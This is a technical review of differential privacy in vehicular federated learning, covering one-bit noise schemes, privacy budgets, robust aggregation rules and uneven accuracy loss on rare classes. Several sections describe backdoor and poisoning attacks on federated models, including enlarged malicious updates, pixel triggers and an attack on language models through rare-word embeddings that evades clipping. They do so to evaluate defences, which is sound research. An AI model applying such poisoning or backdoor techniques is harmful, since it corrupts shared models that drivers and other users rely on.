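A routing model chooses which way a car turns at each junction. It learns from trips, so its updates can reveal where a driver starts out. Salehi, Aras and colleagues (2026) trained such a model with local DP in *Communication-Efficient Private Federated Reinforcement Learning with Post-Quantum Authentication for Vehicular Networks*. They compared Gaussian and Laplace noise with two methods in which a vehicle sends only one random bit per parameter.

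The experiment ran in SUMO, an open-source traffic simulator, on a network with 10 junctions and 30 one-way road segments. Fifty learning vehicles started from five different roads and drove among other traffic toward the same destination. The training method comes from *FLDQN* (Mamond, Kundroo and colleagues, 2025), which reported that it cut travel time by more than 34.6% on average compared with vehicles that did not cooperate.

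Each vehicle trains a network with 29,653 parameters that estimates how good each possible turn is. The reward for a turn is minus the number of seconds spent on the next road, with an extra penalty for repeating a road. In each of 100 rounds, every vehicle makes ten practice trips and uploads its parameters to a roadside unit, which acts as the server and averages them.

### One random bit per parameter

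The one-bit method comes from Sun, Qian and Chen (2020), in *LDP-FL*. For each parameter, let x be the difference between the vehicle's new value and the value in the shared model. The vehicle clips x to the range from −r to r, where r = 0.02 in the routing experiment. It then draws a bit that is 1 with probability

q = 1/2 + x/(2rα), where α = (e^ε + 1)/(e^ε − 1).

The server reads a 1 as a change of +rα and a 0 as a change of −rα. At ε = 1, α is about 2.16, so every bit counts as a change of +0.043 or −0.043, although no clipped change exceeds 0.02. The larger values make up for the bits that point the wrong way. If a parameter has risen by 0.01, its bit is 1 with a probability of 61.6%, and the changes the server reads from many such bits average 0.01.

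This is a form of randomised response. The probability of a 1 ranges from 26.9% for the largest decrease to 73.1% for the largest increase. These probabilities differ by a factor of e, so one bit satisfies ε = 1 for one parameter.

If n vehicles draw their bits independently, the mean squared error of an averaged parameter is at most r²α²/n. For r = 0.02, ε = 1 and n = 50, α² is about 4.68 and the bound is 3.746 × 10⁻⁵. Salehi and colleagues measured slightly less, 3.717 × 10⁻⁵. The exact error is smaller than the bound by the average squared change divided by n, so the gap implies that one vehicle typically changed a parameter by about 0.004 in a round. The error in the averaged parameter was typically about 0.006, so even after averaging 50 vehicles, the noise was larger than the typical change from one vehicle.

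### Errors that cancel in pairs

*CorBin-FL* (Salehi, Mia and colleagues, 2024) reduced this error by having vehicles draw their bits in pairs. The two vehicles in a pair share a random number V between 0 and 1. One sends a 1 if V is below its own q, and the other sends a 1 if 1 − V is below its own q. Because 1 − V has the same distribution as V, each vehicle's bit has the same probabilities as before.

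Suppose neither vehicle's parameter has changed, so q is 0.5 for both. If V is 0.3, one vehicle sends a 1 and the other, whose number is 0.7, sends a 0. The server decodes these as +0.043 and −0.043, which cancel. If both parameters have risen by 0.01, the bits differ 77% of the time and are both 1 otherwise. The server's estimate still averages 0.01, but its squared error is 62% lower than with independent bits.

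The cancellation works best when the two changes are small or opposite. In the routing experiment, most changes were small compared with r, and pairing reduced the measured error from 3.717 × 10⁻⁵ to 0.145 × 10⁻⁵, a factor of about 26. The general bound guarantees only a factor of two at ε = 1.

Pairing also creates a new secret to protect. Anyone who knows V can tell from a bit whether the parameter lies above or below a known threshold, so ε becomes infinite. In the routing system, the vehicles derive all the pairs and random numbers from one secret they all share. If a single vehicle passed this secret to the roadside unit, all 50 would lose the DP guarantee. Salehi and colleagues assume this does not happen, so drivers have to trust every other vehicle in the group.

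They also propose a partly paired method in which each vehicle uses the shared number with probability λ and a private one otherwise. At λ = 0.75, the error was 54% lower than with independent bits, but the ε of one parameter rises from 1 to 2.63 against someone who knows the shared number. It would be infinite if vehicles always used the shared number.

### Travel time and arrival rate

After each round, Salehi and colleagues tested the shared model on three fixed traffic scenarios, with a limit of 600 seconds per trip. The table gives the mean travel time in seconds over the last ten rounds, with the standard deviation over five random seeds. In these runs, every vehicle took part in every round. Without privacy protection, the mean travel time was 111.8 ± 36.7 seconds.

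| Method | ε = 0.3 | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 | ε = 2 | ε = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paired bits | 165.3 ± 21.4 | 137.9 ± 59.7 | 144.7 ± 26.5 | 118.6 ± 23.1 | 125.7 ± 24.5 |
| Independent bits | 206.6 ± 33.2 | 199.5 ± 21.8 | 187.7 ± 25.3 | 126.7 ± 45.5 | 138.3 ± 38.3 |
| Laplace noise | 257.1 ± 19.7 | 215.1 ± 19.6 | 196.9 ± 37.8 | 148.4 ± 15.9 | 121.5 ± 20.0 |
| Gaussian noise | 412.8 ± 30.5 | 323.8 ± 56.4 | 226.2 ± 41.8 | 186.1 ± 30.9 | 164.6 ± 43.1 |

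The next table gives the percentage of vehicles that reached their destination. Without privacy, it was 89.8%. The standard deviations range from 4.5 to 16.1 percentage points.

| Method | ε = 0.3 | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 | ε = 2 | ε = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paired bits | 78.7 | 84.9 | 87.1 | 92.1 | 87.8 |
| Independent bits | 71.1 | 71.3 | 78.3 | 91.9 | 90.8 |
| Laplace noise | 60.7 | 68.0 | 74.8 | 83.6 | 89.2 |
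| Gaussian noise | 22.8 | 45.7 | 67.3 | 78.5 | 82.4 |

With paired bits, travel time was 48% higher at ε = 0.3 and 29% higher at ε = 1 than without privacy. The increase at ε = 0.3 is probably real (p ≈ 0.03 in a simple test on the reported means and spreads). From ε = 0.5 upwards, five seeds are too few to distinguish paired bits from training without privacy.

The advantage of paired over independent bits is also uncertain. In Salehi and colleagues' seed-by-seed comparison, paired bits were faster on average at every ε, by 8 to 62 seconds. But the 95% confidence interval excluded zero only at ε = 1, where the advantage was 43.1 ± 26.5 seconds. If the methods were equally good, at least one of five independent comparisons would exclude zero more than a fifth of the time. A comparison with ten seeds at ε = 1 gave a similar advantage of 45.8 ± 38.0 seconds, which makes chance a less likely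 explanation. None of the differences in arrival rate was statistically clear.

A smaller error in the averaged parameters did not reliably mean shorter trips. In the runs with ten seeds, travel time was 184 seconds with independent bits and 138 seconds with fully paired bits. Partial pairing with λ = 0.25 reduced the error by only 6%, yet travel time was 149 seconds. Such a small reduction in noise is unlikely to provide most of the benefit of full pairing, and variation between runs probably explains much of the shorter travel time with partial pairing.

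Gaussian noise gives poor results partly because the guarantee covers one parameter at a time, which removes its usual advantage over Laplace noise. At ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, Gaussian noise on one parameter has about 12 times the variance of the one-bit method, and Laplace noise has about 1.7 times. At ε = 5, Laplace noise has less than a third of the one-bit method's variance, because rounding to one bit adds an error that remains even at a very large ε. This fits the short travel time with Laplace noise in the last column.

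Failed trips strongly affect the average trip times because each is counted by how long it lasted, up to 600 seconds. If all of them had run to the limit, they would account for about 61 of the 111.8 seconds without privacy and 128 of the 165.3 seconds with paired bits at ε = 0.3. The increase could therefore come entirely from vehicles that never arrived. A trip also ends when the vehicle reaches a dead end, so a quick failure can lower the mean. This probably happened with Gaussian noise at ε = 0.3, where 77% of the vehicles failed. If they had all driven for 600 seconds, the mean would have been above 460 seconds instead of 412.8.

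Travel time does not measure safety either. The trained model only chooses turns, while SUMO controls speed and following distance. According to the *Safety* page of SUMO's documentation, the simulator's default driving model is supposed to always keep a set minimum gap to the car ahead. SUMO also outputs time to collision and harsh braking, but Salehi and colleagues do not report them. Their results can show that noise sends cars on detours, but not whether it would make a driving model more dangerous.

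### A privacy budget for each parameter in each round

Every ε in the tables applies to one parameter in one round. A single bit reveals little about that parameter, but the server sees all 29,653 bits of an upload. By simple addition, an ε of 0.3 per parameter comes to about 8,900 for one upload and about 890,000 for 100 rounds.

Even with a tighter calculation, the bits at ε = 0.3 give a μ of about 52 for two uploads that differ in every parameter by as much as clipping allows. A μ of 10 already offers practically no protection. Real uploads differ much less, but a formal guarantee has to cover the worst case.

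Sun and colleagues recognised that the budget would grow to ε multiplied by the number of rounds and the number of parameters. To prevent this, their clients send each parameter separately through an anonymous channel after a random delay, so the server cannot tell which parameters belong together. This would not work in the routing system as designed, because each upload carries a signature to keep out forged updates, which also identifies the vehicle and links all its bits across rounds. Removing the signature might not be enough, since a server can sometimes match updates to vehicles from their content, as *Privacy Leakage in Federated Learning* describes.

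An engineer could instead set a budget for the whole upload and divide it among the parameters, as *LDP-Fed* (2020) does with a related privacy measure. Dividing ε = 1 among 29,653 parameters gives each about 0.00003. Salehi and colleagues use tighter accounting to prove that the partly paired method can protect one complete upload at ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵ with a budget of about 0.001 per parameter. The proof holds even if the server knows the pairs, as long as it does not know the shared random numbers.

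With this budget, the probability that a bit is 1 lies between 49.97% and 50.03%, whatever the vehicle has learned. The table shows the calculated mean squared error of one averaged parameter for 50 vehicles, assuming their parameters have not changed.

| Method | Error at ε = 1 for a whole upload |
|---|---|
| Partly paired bits (λ = 0.627) | 19.03 |
| Independent bits | 22.79 |
| Gaussian noise | 22.79 |
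| Laplace noise | 45.55 |

Partial pairing reduces the error by 16.5%, and Gaussian noise is now as good as independent bits. All these errors are hundreds of thousands of times larger than the error of 3.7 × 10⁻⁵ measured with a budget of 1 per parameter. Even with partly paired bits, the typical error in a parameter is about 4.4, more than 200 times the largest change that clipping allows. Salehi and colleagues report no routing results at this level of privacy, and useful training seems very unlikely with so much noise.

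*Group privacy for personalized federated learning* (2022) describes the same difficulty for a model with 1.2 million parameters. A low ε for the whole model would destroy its accuracy, and an ε high enough for good accuracy would be "practically meaningless" as a formal guarantee.

The proof also covers only one upload. If each vehicle sent 100 uploads with this much noise, the total ε would be roughly 10 at δ = 10⁻⁵. The travel times in the tables therefore show the performance lost under a far weaker guarantee than one that protects a driver's whole contribution.

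### Guessing where a vehicle started

The formal guarantee is so weak for a whole upload that Salehi and colleagues also measured how much an attacker could learn in practice. They assigned each of the 50 vehicles one of ten starting roads, which stayed fixed throughout training. The roadside unit acted as the attacker and tried to infer each vehicle's starting road from the uploads it received. Random guessing would be right 10% of the time.

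In the stronger of two attacks, the attacker ran its own simulations of the same road network, so it knew where every vehicle had started. It fed 60 fixed traffic situations to each uploaded model and recorded how the model's ratings of the possible turns differed from the shared model's. A classifier trained on these differences guessed the vehicles' starting roads in a new run. The table shows its accuracy at ε = 0.3, with the standard deviation over three seeds.

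| Rounds observed | No privacy (%) | Paired bits (%) | Independent bits (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 46.0 ± 7.2 | 13.3 ± 4.2 | 11.3 ± 2.3 |
| 50 | 76.7 ± 6.1 | 14.7 ± 4.2 | 10.7 ± 5.0 |
| 100 | 91.3 ± 1.2 | 30.0 ± 10.6 | 22.0 ± 4.0 |

The random bits clearly hindered this attack, but they protected less over time. The attack's accuracy roughly doubled between rounds 50 and 100, as expected with repeated releases. The attacker did best by averaging a vehicle's uploads over many rounds, which reduces the noise but preserves the effect of the starting road. Longer training would probably reveal more.

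The eight-point difference between paired and independent bits may be due to chance, because there were only three seeds and the standard deviation was 10.6 points. If the group secret stays hidden, one vehicle's bits have the same probabilities under both methods, so there is no obvious reason pairing should make them much easier to interpret.

In the other attack, the roadside unit had the starting roads of ten vehicles and used their uploads to infer the starting roads of the other 40. After 100 rounds, its inferences were right 69% of the time without privacy, 13% with paired bits and 12% with independent bits.

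Salehi and colleagues tested the attacks only at ε = 0.3, where routing was also worst. They did not measure how well the starting roads stay hidden at higher ε, where travel times were better. At ε = 1 the one-bit method has about a tenth of the noise variance, so an attacker might need only around ten rounds to learn what took 100 at ε = 0.3.

### Unreliable radio links

The results so far assume that every message arrives. Salehi and colleagues repeated the training at ε = 1 with simulated radio links to a single roadside unit. A vehicle could contribute only if it received the current model and then delivered its own upload in time. Just over half of the vehicles received the model.

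One-bit uploads are much easier to deliver. Including the signature, they were 8.65 kilobytes, compared with 113.76 for ordinary uploads. About 99% of the one-bit uploads that vehicles started to send eventually arrived, compared with 76% of ordinary uploads without privacy. The difference grew with distance. In a separate run, at 125 to 150 metres from the roadside unit, every attempt to send a one-bit upload succeeded, compared with 3% of attempts to send ordinary uploads.

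| Method | Travel time, perfect links (s) | Travel time, radio links (s) | Arrivals, radio links (%) | Updates per round, radio links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No privacy | 111.8 ± 36.7 | 152.6 ± 20.2 | 80.4 | 19.6 |
| Paired bits | 144.7 ± 26.5 | 167.0 ± 33.5 | 79.8 | 26.5 |
| Independent bits | 187.7 ± 25.3 | 194.9 ± 53.0 | 72.8 | 26.5 |
| Laplace noise | 196.9 ± 37.8 | 218.4 ± 33.3 | 66.4 | 20.4 |
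| Gaussian noise | 226.2 ± 41.8 | 290.3 ± 28.3 | 51.8 | 20.6 |

With radio links, the gap between paired bits and training without privacy shrank from 33 to 14 seconds. The private method also compresses the updates, so the server receives about a third more of them, and the smaller gap doesn't mean that privacy does less harm on a poor connection. Isolating the effect of DP would require a comparison with vehicles that compress their updates without adding noise for privacy, which Salehi and colleagues do not report.

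Lost messages also remove much of the benefit of pairing, because the vehicles form pairs before anyone knows which uploads will arrive. With 26.5 of 50 uploads arriving per round, a received bit's partner also arrives only about 52% of the time, and without the partner the bit's error doesn't cancel. By a rough calculation, this reduces pairing's advantage in squared error from a factor of 26 to a factor of two. Travel time was still 14.3% (28 seconds) lower with paired bits than with independent bits, but this difference is small compared with the variation between seeds.

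## Clipping and noise as filters for faulty updates

A vehicle with a broken sensor, or one that an attacker controls, can send an update that damages the shared model. Some driving studies, including Chen and colleagues on trajectory prediction and Gül and colleagues on driver monitoring, credit DP with filtering out such updates. This claim mixes three effects. Clipping limits how far one vehicle can move the model. Noise can drown out a small manipulation. Models trained with DP also fit unusual examples poorly, so a high loss can indicate bad data.

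### One faulty vehicle among ten

Suppose nine working vehicles send changes of 0.6, 0.7 and so on up to 1.4 for one parameter, so the correct average is 1.0. A tenth, faulty vehicle sends −20. The table compares three ways of combining the ten values. In the last column, a second faulty vehicle replaces the one that sent 1.0, which leaves the correct average unchanged.

| Rule | One vehicle sends −20 | One vehicle sends −1.5 | Two vehicles send −20 |
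|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | −1.10 | 0.75 | −3.20 |
| Clipped mean (C = 1.5) | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Trimmed mean (one value dropped at each end) | 0.95 | 0.95 | −1.68 |

The plain mean moves the parameter in the wrong direction. Clipping shortens the faulty vehicle's −20 to −1.5, which makes the error much smaller, but the faulty value still counts. An attacker who knows the bound can send −1.5 directly, and clipping won't reduce it. The trimmed mean sorts the values of each parameter, drops the k highest and k lowest, and averages the rest. It removes the faulty value but also drops a 1.4 from an honest vehicle. With two faulty vehicles and k = 1, one −20 remains in the average, and the result is worse than with clipping.

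Krum compares whole updates instead of single parameters. For n vehicles, of which up to f may be faulty, it adds up the squared distances from each update to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours and uses only the update with the lowest total. In the example with one faulty vehicle, each total covers seven neighbours. The faulty update's total is about 3,058, while 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 tie for the lowest at 0.44. The result is therefore close to the correct value, but Krum loses the benefit of averaging. Multi-Krum averages several of the updates with the lowest totals.

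### How much the noise adds

Zero-mean noise can hide a small shift caused by a faulty vehicle, but it does not correct the average error. Under central DP, one attacker can shift the average by at most C/n in a round, which equals the noise's standard deviation, σC/n, when σ = 1. Shifts in the same direction add up faster than the noise, so after T rounds the attacker's total shift can be up to √T/σ times the standard deviation of the accumulated noise. This ratio is the privacy parameter μ, so noise too weak to hide whether a vehicle took part is also too weak to hide the total shift from an attacker who takes part in every round. Honest vehicles may undo some of the damage.

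The DP guarantee can also limit an attack directly. Suppose an engineer trains many models on the same data with fresh noise each time, and 10% of them misclassify a certain image. Under pure DP with ε = 1, adding one poisoned record can raise this share to at most 27%, so a majority vote among the models stays correct. With two poisoned records the limit is 74%, so the guarantee no longer protects the vote. At ε = 8, the guarantee doesn't protect the vote against even one poisoned record.

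*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) develops this idea with much tighter accounting and tests it on handwritten digits and small photographs. A backdoor attack also changes the image given to the finished model, such as by adding a trigger, so the method adds noise both during training and to test images. Its guarantee applies to a vote over many random runs, so a manufacturer that trains one model and sends it to every car gets only a limit on the probability that this model is wrong.

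### Finding bad examples by their loss

*Robust Anomaly Detection and Backdoor Attack Detection Via Differential Privacy* (Du, Jia and Song, 2019) uses DP training to find bad examples. An ordinary network with millions of parameters can memorise a few odd training examples, and their loss then looks normal. DP-SGD limits the influence of each example, so the model learns the common pattern and the odd examples keep a high loss.

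They trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and reconstructs it, on 60,000 images of digits after replacing some of them with images of letters. The letters should have the highest reconstruction error. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve, which measures how well the error separates letters from digits. A perfect score is 100.

| Training | 0.1% letters | 0.5% letters | 5% letters | 10% letters |
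|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.9 | 92.1 | 84.3 | 72.2 |
| Clipping only | 99.9 | 98.3 | 83.9 | 77.8 |
| Clipping, σ = 1 | 100 | 98.3 | 94.9 | 81.9 |
| Clipping, σ = 5 | 99.9 | 98.5 | 96.8 | 95.3 |
| Clipping, σ = 10 | 90.2 | 91.9 | 96.6 | 97.1 |

With 5% or 10% letters, clipping alone changed little, but adding noise improved the score greatly. With only 0.1% letters, there was nothing to improve, and strong noise lowered the score. Small differences are unreliable, since with 0.5% letters the score fell to 94.9 at σ = 0.01 and rose again to 98.4 at σ = 0.1.

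Du and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the gap in loss between outliers and normal data. With c outliers, the bound weakens as c·ε grows, which fits the finding that more outliers call for more noise. But it becomes meaningless once c·ε exceeds about 0.4. Even the smallest share in the table is 60 letters, which would require ε below 0.007, so the theorem does not guarantee the reported results.

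The second test was to detect abnormal sessions in the logs of a distributed file system. In its best published result, the existing detector missed 619 anomalies and raised 833 false alarms. With DP training at σ = 1, these fell to 383 missed anomalies and 762 false alarms. The training data contained only sessions labelled normal, so the noise probably helped by preventing the model from memorising rare normal sequences.

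In their backdoor test, clipping provided most of the protection. They changed four pixels in 1% of the training digits and gave those images a wrong label. After ordinary training, the trigger worked on 97.1% of test images. Clipping alone reduced this to 0.35%, and adding noise of σ = 0.1 reduced it to 0.28%. Accuracy on clean images fell from about 99% to 98%. The score for detecting poisoned images rose from 27 to 92 with clipping and to 95 with added noise. Noise this weak offers practically no privacy.

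All these experiments trained one model on data in one place. In a fleet, the server can't compute the loss on images that stay in the cars, and a malicious car could report a false loss. An honest car could use the method to find corrupted frames in its own recordings, but uncorrupted frames from unusual roads also have a high loss.

### Clipping against backdoors in federated training

Early studies differed on whether clipping and noise can defend against federated backdoors without reducing accuracy too much. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018) reports that client-level DP weakened a backdoor only at settings that also reduced the model's accuracy on its main task. The attack was more sensitive to clipping than to noise, because a backdoored model lies far from the current shared model.

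Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019) were more optimistic in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*. They used handwritten digits from 3,383 people, with 30 clients per round. One attacker in each round tried to make the model read certain people's sevens as ones, and enlarged its update to outweigh the other 29. In most rounds, 90% of honest updates had a length below 2. Clipping updates to a length of 3 stopped the attack with almost no loss of accuracy. A bound of 5 did not stop it, but adding a little noise after clipping helped. They chose the amount of noise to stop attacks, not to give a useful privacy guarantee.

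Naseri, Hayes and De Cristofaro (2020), in *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning*, repeated this setup with real privacy budgets. They used 2,400 clients, 24 per round, and one attacker per round whose trigger was a single white pixel.

| Defence | Accuracy on digits (%) | Backdoor success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92 | 88 |
| Clipping, bound 5 | about 90 | 37 |
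| Clipping, bound 5, weak noise | about 90 | 16 |
| Clipping, bound 3 | about 90 | 7 |
| Central DP, ε = 8 | 83 | 38 |
| Central DP, ε = 3 | 78 | 6 |
| Local DP, ε = 7.5 | 82 | 47 |
| Local DP, ε = 3 | 62 or 69 | 10 |

The paper by Naseri and colleagues gives two values for the accuracy of local DP at ε = 3. They conclude that DP defends better than clipping or weak noise, but their summary compares it with clipping at a bound of 5. Clipping at a bound of 3 defended as well as central DP at ε = 3, to within one percentage point, and its accuracy was about 12 points higher. On small photographs, central DP reduced the backdoor's success rate to 8%, compared with 26% for clipping, but they report only one clipping bound for that task, and a tighter one might have closed the gap.

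Under local DP, attackers can skip the clipping and noise. When only honest clients applied them, the backdoor worked better than with no defence. A likely reason is that the noise weakened only the honest updates. Under central DP, attackers can't skip the clipping because the server clips every update itself.

Later attacks have also evaded clipping. *Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning by Rare Embeddings and Gradient Ensembling* (2022) describes an attack on language models that changes only the parameters for rare words. Clipping and weak noise hardly reduced the attack's final success at settings that preserved normal accuracy. *Your Privacy My Cloak* (2026) is about backdoors in federated learning with DP.

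### Filters for vehicles that don't use DP

*OES-Fed* filters out faulty vehicles without adding noise. It is meant for fleets in which shaking or blocked cameras spoil some vehicles' training. In each round, the server compares the accuracy of each vehicle's model with that of the shared model and uses clustering to find outliers. It also smooths each vehicle's accuracy over past rounds, so one bad round counts for less. Vehicles with weak models get extra training passes, and those with strong models get fewer.

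With the filter and 40 simulated vehicles, accuracy on 200 test photographs of vehicles was 77.9%, compared with 45.5% for federated averaging. On digits it was 98.7% compared with 96.3%, and on small colour photographs 61.8% compared with 19.7%. The 19.7% baseline is suspiciously low for a task with ten classes. The experiment changed the amount of training as well as the filter, and the paper does not describe adding any camera faults to the images. The gains may be real, but they can't be attributed to removing bad camera data. Under DP, the accuracy values the filter uses would also need noise.

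Uddin, Nayeem and Bhuiyan (2026) ran a more direct test in *Robust Federated Learning for Anomaly Detection in Connected Autonomous Vehicle Networks*. Ten simulated vehicles trained a small network to recognise malicious messages on the CAN bus, which links a car's control units. Four of the vehicles were malicious and swapped the labels "normal" and "attack", enlarged their updates fivefold, or planted a backdoor. The table shows F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, for the main runs. The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates.

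| Rule | No attack | Swapped labels | Enlarged updates | Backdoor success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 0.906 | 0.693 | 0.656 | 99.0 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.906 | 0.732 | 0.655 | Not reported |
| Median of each parameter | 0.911 | 0.836 | 0.911 | 95.9 |
| Geometric median | 0.908 | 0.880 | 0.913 | 95.2 |
| Krum | 0.907 | 0.852 | 0.852 | Not reported |
| Multi-Krum | 0.910 | 0.887 | 0.890 | 4.1 |

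Plain averaging and the trimmed mean did no better against enlarged updates than a model that labels every message an attack, which would score about 0.655. The trimmed mean had done well in *SecureDrive-FL* with two attackers out of six, but there were too many attackers for it to remove here. The widest trimming that Uddin and colleagues tested drops three values at each end, so at least one of four malicious values remains if they all lie on the same side. Dropping three values instead of one raised the score against enlarged updates from 0.655 to 0.831.

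Both kinds of median stopped the enlarged updates but not the backdoored ones, which were of normal size and whose value for each parameter may have been ordinary. Clipping would probably have the same limits, since it can shorten an enlarged update but has little effect on one of normal length. The study didn't test clipping or DP.

The exact scores are uncertain. In a repeat with three random seeds, the geometric median averaged 0.741 against swapped labels, far below the 0.880 in the table. The standard deviation between seeds was only 0.005, so something besides the seed must have changed. Multi-Krum was still clearly the best against swapped labels, with 0.853.

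### Why noise makes faulty updates harder to find

Krum, medians and trimmed means all assume that honest updates resemble each other, but local DP makes them more scattered. In the example with ten vehicles, suppose each honest vehicle adds noise with σ = 1 before it uploads, while the attacker sends −1.5 without noise. In more than a third of rounds, at least one honest value would be lower than the attacker's. A trimmed mean that drops one value at each end would then discard the lowest honest value and keep the attacker's.

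Guerraoui, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in SGD*, analysed this conflict for vehicles or other workers that each send one noisy gradient per step. ("Byzantine" is the usual term for participants that may send anything.) The known proofs that a robust rule works require

√(V + d·s²)/‖g‖ ≤ k,

where V is the natural variance of the honest gradients, d the number of parameters, s the standard deviation of the noise on each, and g the true gradient. The limit k depends on the rule. For one that averages the n − f gradients lying closest together, k is (n − f)/(√8·f), which was the highest limit among the rules they considered.

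With ten vehicles, one of them malicious, k is about 3.2. For a model with a million parameters, gradients clipped to length 1, batches of 32 images, and ε = 1 per step at δ = 10⁻⁵, the noise alone makes the left side of the condition at least 303. Each vehicle would need batches of about 3,000 images to meet the condition, or about 18,000 if four of the ten were malicious. For Krum and the median, the batch size has to grow with √(nd).

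Another experiment tested the closest-together rule on a model with only 69 parameters that recognises phishing websites, using 11 workers, five of them malicious. At a batch size of 50, training worked with either the noise or the attack alone, but the two together noticeably reduced the protection. At a batch size of 500, training worked even with both.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a rule may still work when it fails. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *On the Privacy-Robustness-Utility Trilemma in Distributed Learning*, later called the underlying definition of robustness restrictive and found a less pessimistic result. They consider n vehicles with m examples each, of which f vehicles are malicious, and a server that follows the rules but may spy on drivers. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the error of any method that is both private and robust is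 at least

d/(ε²nm²) + (f/n)·1/(ε²m²) + (f/n)·G²,

where G measures how much the honest vehicles' gradients differ.

The first and last terms are the errors added by privacy alone and by robustness alone. The middle term is the extra error from combining them. It is only f/d times the first term, so it is negligible with three malicious vehicles and a million parameters. The total error can still be large, because the privacy term remains and grows with the size of the model. The last term also remains however weak the privacy is, because an attacker can hide among honest vehicles that drive on very different roads.

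To reach this limit, Allouah and colleagues had to design a new rule. For every possible group of n − f updates, it measures how far the group spreads in its most spread-out direction, then averages the group with the smallest such spread. DP noise spreads evenly over all directions and adds little to any one of them, whereas a damaging update has to stand out in some direction. The median lacks this advantage, and the middle term of their upper bound is d times larger when it is used, so the malicious vehicles could multiply the error due to privacy by roughly f instead of adding almost nothing to it.

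As published, the rule is far too slow for a fleet, because with 100 vehicles and 10 attackers it would have to check about 17 trillion groups. The proof of the lower limit covers only very small ε, at most about 0.007 for 100 vehicles with 1,000 examples each. The proof of the matching upper limit covers only losses with a single, bowl-shaped minimum, which neural networks don't have. The guarantee also protects only one example at a time. Protecting everything a driver contributed would reduce m to about 1 and make the two terms that contain ε up to a million times larger for a vehicle with 1,000 examples.

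### When the two work together

The conflict between privacy and robustness largely disappears if drivers trust the server. The server can then compare the original updates, remove the faulty ones and add noise only to the combined result. Allouah and colleagues cite proofs that privacy and robustness reinforce each other in this case. Both require limiting how much a few participants can change the outcome.

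The server still has to match the noise to the filter. The usual noise of σC/n is enough only for a plain average of clipped updates. With Krum, adding or removing one vehicle can make the server switch from one vehicle's update to another up to 2C away. The noise would have to be 2n times as large, or 20 times for ten vehicles. A server that applies Krum and then adds the usual noise doesn't provide the ε it reports.

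The conditions are stricter if drivers don't trust the server. Malicious vehicles must be a small minority, honest vehicles need similar data, and each vehicle needs large batches relative to the size of the model. Training fewer parameters, as with LoRA, makes the last condition easier to meet. Distributed DP needs less noise per vehicle, but its encryption prevents the server from comparing updates. Even clipping then requires each vehicle to prove that its hidden update is short enough. In 2019, Sun and colleagues described efficient proofs of this kind as an open research problem.

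In *Cellular Traffic Prediction via Byzantine-robust Asynchronous Federated Learning*, Ma, Yang and Jiao (2025) train a model to predict the load on mobile-phone networks. Clients add noise to the training inputs instead of the updates, which avoids adding noise to every parameter. A penalty in the training objective limits the influence of malicious clients. But the formulas add no noise to the values to be predicted, even though these are later measurements from the same client. A version for vehicle trajectories would have to protect a car's future positions as well as its past ones.

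## Accuracy in rare road situations

Clipping shortens a long update whether it comes from a car with a broken sensor or from a working car that has just passed an overturned lorry. Differential privacy can therefore reduce accuracy most in situations that few vehicles have recorded, and average accuracy barely reflects this loss.

### How an average hides the loss

Suppose 98% of the scenes in a test are ordinary and 2% are rare, such as a pedestrian on an unlit road in heavy rain. Suppose also that differential privacy lowers a detector's accuracy from 95% to 94% on the ordinary scenes and from 80% to 50% on the rare ones.

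| Scenes | Accuracy without DP (%) | Accuracy with DP (%) | Errors per 100,000 scenes without DP | Errors per 100,000 scenes with DP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (98%) | 95 | 94 | 4,900 | 5,880 |
| Rare (2%) | 80 | 50 | 400 | 1,000 |
| All | 94.70 | 93.12 | 5,300 | 6,880 |

Errors in rare scenes increase by a factor of 2.5 and account for 38% of all the additional errors. Average accuracy falls by only about 1.6 percentage points, the same drop that a slight decline across all kinds of scenes would produce.

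Averaging a score over classes helps only if the rare situation is its own class, and night or rain can affect every class. The average can also hide a complete failure on one class. Gül and colleagues report a macro-F1 of 73.7% and an accuracy of 74.0% in their poisoning test of DP-SGD. With ten classes of similar size, these two figures would be close even if the model never recognised one of the classes.

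### Large gradients from small groups

Bagdasaryan, Poursaeed and Shmatikov (2019), in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, measured the uneven loss of accuracy on handwritten digits. They cut the number of eights in the training data from 5,851 to 500 and kept about 6,000 images of each of the other digits. They trained a small network with a clipping bound of 1, a noise multiplier of 0.8 and batches of 256, which gave a per-image ε of 6.23.

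DP lowered the network's accuracy on eights from 97% to 77%, and on twos from 99% to 98%. Clipping or noise alone lowered accuracy on eights only to 93%, so most of the loss came from combining them. If eights had been as rare in the test data as in the training data, and the other digits had lost one point like the twos, average accuracy would have fallen by only about 1.2 points.

The lengths of the gradients help explain the result. Early in a run without clipping or noise, the average gradient had a length of 12 for eights and less than 3 for well-represented digits, so clipping both to length 1 removes far more of the gradient for eights. An average batch also has only two or three eights. Their clipped gradients add up to a length of at most about 2.3, which is three times the standard deviation of the noise in any one direction. The clipped gradients of the roughly 28 twos in the same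 batch can add up to 35 times that standard deviation.

Longer training did not close the gap. Larger batches narrowed it but raised ε. With only 50 training images of the digit 8, the network could not learn to recognize it at any ε below 10.

How much accuracy a class loses under differential privacy depends on more than its rarity. Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested a private model on photographs of plants and animals. It nearly matched the ordinary model on large classes and did much worse on small ones, but it still recognised reptiles well although they were fairly rare, perhaps because classes with distinctive features need fewer examples.

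Another experiment used federated learning with 80,000 users to train a model to predict the next word in Reddit posts. Average accuracy was about 18% with and without DP. But the private model did worse for users with vocabularies of 500 to 1,000 words, and better for those with extremely small ones. The noise multiplier was only about 0.01, which offers practically no privacy, so clipping probably caused most of the difference.

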